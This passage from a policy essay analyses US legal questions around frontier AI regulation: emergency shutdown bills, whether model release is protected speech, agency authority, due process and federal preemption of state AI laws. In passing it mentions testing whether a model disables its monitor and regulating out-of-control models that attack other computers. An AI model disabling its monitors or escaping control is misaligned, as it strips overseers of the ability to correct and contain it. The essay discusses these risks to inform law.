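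A hostile Secretary could therefore issue a provisional order just before a major release and let it lapse after up to 45 days. Because no final order would follow, a court might never review it. The bill bars the Secretary from repeating the order without materially different facts, but one delay could be enough to help a competitor. By contrast, Lin issued a preliminary injunction in March, the same month as the designation, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Congress could fix this by letting a judge suspend a provisional order when there is strong evidence of retaliation.

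Neither bill expressly forbids retaliation or requires anyone independent of the president to agree to an order. The Secretary of Commerce would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but would also appoint that person and could ignore the advice. Requiring the agency to go to court first, as Anthropic has suggested, would be a stronger check but would take longer.

The FRONTIER Act also leaves a gap. Officials may restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's procedure, but this rule applies only if that risk is a substantial part of their reason. The Pentagon's stated reason was the reliability of a supplier, so the rule would probably not have protected Anthropic.

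Officials can also abuse a power by refusing to use it against a friendly company. Under both bills, the Secretary "may" act but does not have to. The FRONTIER Act would make it harder to hide a warning, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive the independent verifiers' reports.

### Is releasing a model speech?

Even an honest official could lose in court if the law is badly drafted. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might treat secrecy rules for AI research and a requirement for government approval before a model's release. Scher works at MIRI, so the paper is written for people who want such laws to survive, but it openly discusses where they might fail.

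The First Amendment protects speech, and courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. In the 1990s a researcher named Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. The courts that heard the case protected source code, which people write and read, but the appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, which only instructs a machine. The decision does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether code is speech.

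Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, which they consider more like object code because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. It probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and teach. It probably also protects text that a person produces with a model, as that person's own speech.

A developer could reply that a language model's only function is expression, so a court cannot separate the model from its output. The Supreme Court has also protected people's right to receive speech, even foreign propaganda, so users could argue that banning a model violates that right. Mark and Scher therefore advise lawmakers to draft laws as if First Amendment protection were strong.

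#### Which level of scrutiny?

If releasing a model is protected speech, whether a restriction survives depends on how strictly a court examines it. A law that targets speech because of its content, such as a ban on showing cannabis in public announcements, faces strict scrutiny. The government must then have a compelling interest and tailor the law narrowly to it. A law that is neutral about content, such as a ban on all televised announcements after 10 p.m., faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a law substantially related to it.

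A court could apply strict scrutiny to a test of whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon, because the result depends on what the model writes. Testing whether a model disables its monitor is closer to testing conduct, so rules about loss of control are more likely to face a less demanding standard.

The government may have more trouble proving its interest in preventing loss of control. Mark and Scher warn that some courts could find this risk too abstract, whereas biological weapons are a familiar danger. They find some reassurance in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government prohibit even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to show that an attack was imminent.

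They wrote before the attack on Hugging Face, which gives government lawyers a real incident to cite. But a developer could cite the same incident to argue that companies can contain the damage.

#### Licences and secrecy

When a government requires permission before protected speech, courts generally expect four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. They do not require these safeguards for a neutral rule about the time, place or manner of speech. The informal approval system of 2026 would do badly on the first two safeguards because of its secret criteria and lack of a legal deadline.

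The fourth safeguard is a problem for laws requiring developers to prove that their models are safe. If courts decide that releasing a model is protected speech, a statute that refuses a licence whenever the evidence is inconclusive could be unconstitutional. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by dividing the burden of proof, so that developers document their safeguards and officials justify any refusal. They could also regulate internal use separately, since running a model inside a company looks much less like publishing.

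A ban on publishing AI research would be the hardest measure to defend. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test associated with that case, the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, a federal court did stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material. The research ban in MIRI's draft treaty would therefore face serious trouble in an American court. Mark and Scher advise against blanket bans on research.

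#### What courts decided in 2026

The closest ruling on AI and speech in 2026 concerns a California disclosure law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law, and in March a federal judge refused to suspend it, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026* (2026) explains that the court thought the law would probably survive intermediate scrutiny because it served substantial interests without an excessive burden. xAI has appealed.

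This is encouraging for laws such as SB 53, which also require companies to publish information, but it is only a preliminary ruling by one trial court. It is also weak evidence of how courts would treat a power to stop a release, which restricts a company far more than a duty to describe its data.

### What an agency may do

An agency also needs clear authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the major questions doctrine to reject a plan to move electricity generation away from coal, because the environmental agency could not point to clear permission for such a large change. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

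Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to broadly restrict the release of AI models. They doubt that the Defense Production Act, on which Biden based his reporting rules, would support such restrictions, because the Act is meant to secure supplies rather than restrict them. Trump rescinded Biden's order before anyone had tested the point in court. The two shutdown bills largely avoid this problem because they name the actions the Secretary may take.

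Ordinary rulemaking is slow. White House officials may spend up to 90 days reviewing a major proposal, the public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90 days. If both reviews take the full time, these steps take seven to eight months, not counting time to write the rule and answer comments. Approval to collect information from companies can take up to 208 days.

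Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from White House review and public comment. This would help an agency keep up with new models, but it would remove one of the checks on an agency that wants to favour or punish a company. The FRONTIER Act keeps public comment and gives officials 180 days to write its main rules, a deadline that would be difficult to meet on the normal timetable. A compromise would be to let urgent rules take effect at once and expire unless the agency completes the normal process.

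### Notice and a hearing

Due process normally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. An AI developer could make a similar argument if officials revoked its licence.

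Courts let the government act before holding a hearing in an emergency. In 1908, the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled food this way. Courts would probably also allow an immediate order against a model that was attacking other computers, if the company soon had a chance to respond. The FRONTIER Act guarantees a prompt hearing, but the AI Kill Switch Act offers only a petition and later court review, so it is more open to challenge.

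Congress can reduce the risk further by defining when a developer becomes entitled to a licence and making licences expire unless renewed. Officials should also record why they treated one company differently from another, because the Constitution forbids singling one out for no rational reason.

### Should Washington displace the states?

Congress could leave some of these powers to the states, or take them away through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to preempt state AI laws through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

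Trump then turned to the courts. His executive order of 11 December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reports that the task force's only job is to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the government has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or a federal statute.

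A lawsuit can have an effect even without a judgment. In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over its law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026)). Colorado then replaced the law with lighter disclosure rules for 2027, under pressure from industry as well as the courts, according to Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026).

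Frazier makes a democratic argument for national rules, objecting that California's laws affect 300 million Americans who never voted for its legislators. Defenders of state laws can reply that Congress has had years to act and has passed no frontier safety law, while three states have. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good.

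#### Floors and ceilings

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The earlier draft's preemption would have ended after three years, but this clause has no end date. It is unclear whether "new" refers only to future laws. The bill also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations, which suggests that it could reach existing laws. General laws such as negligence would still apply.

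On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would keep state laws that protect the public better than the federal rules and displace weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. The federal rules would become a floor that states may exceed, instead of a ceiling. Trahan had not published the bill text a week later. Lieu, who says he would reject a ceiling, is drafting a separate bill with a floor.

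Incident reporting shows the difference between a floor and a ceiling. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, California now allows 15 days, and a state report has proposed 48 hours. The 72-hour deadline would replace California's 15 days under either approach. If California later adopted the 48-hour deadline, a floor would allow it but a ceiling would not.

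Even a federal ceiling would therefore make reporting faster in California than it is today, and the federal definition would cover a loss of control that injures nobody. A ceiling would become a problem later if the federal rule proved too weak and Congress was slow to change it. A floor avoids that problem but is harder to apply. For example, a state law that required reports within 48 hours, but only when somebody had been injured, would be stricter than the federal rule on time and weaker on coverage. Congress could prevent years of litigation by telling courts to compare each requirement separately.

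The FRONTIER Act's list of preempted subjects covers state rules that require approval before a model's release, but it does not clearly cover a state power to shut down a model in an emergency, which the California report also proposes. California might therefore keep such a power even under the original bill, although a court could decide that it conflicted with the federal procedure.

Giving states these powers as well would help if Washington refused to act against a company it favoured, but state officials could also abuse them. A state order that took a model offline everywhere would invite the objection xAI raised against Colorado, that the Constitution does not let one state regulate conduct beyond its borders. California could weaken that objection by limiting its orders to computers and users in the state, but an out-of-control model could keep running elsewhere.
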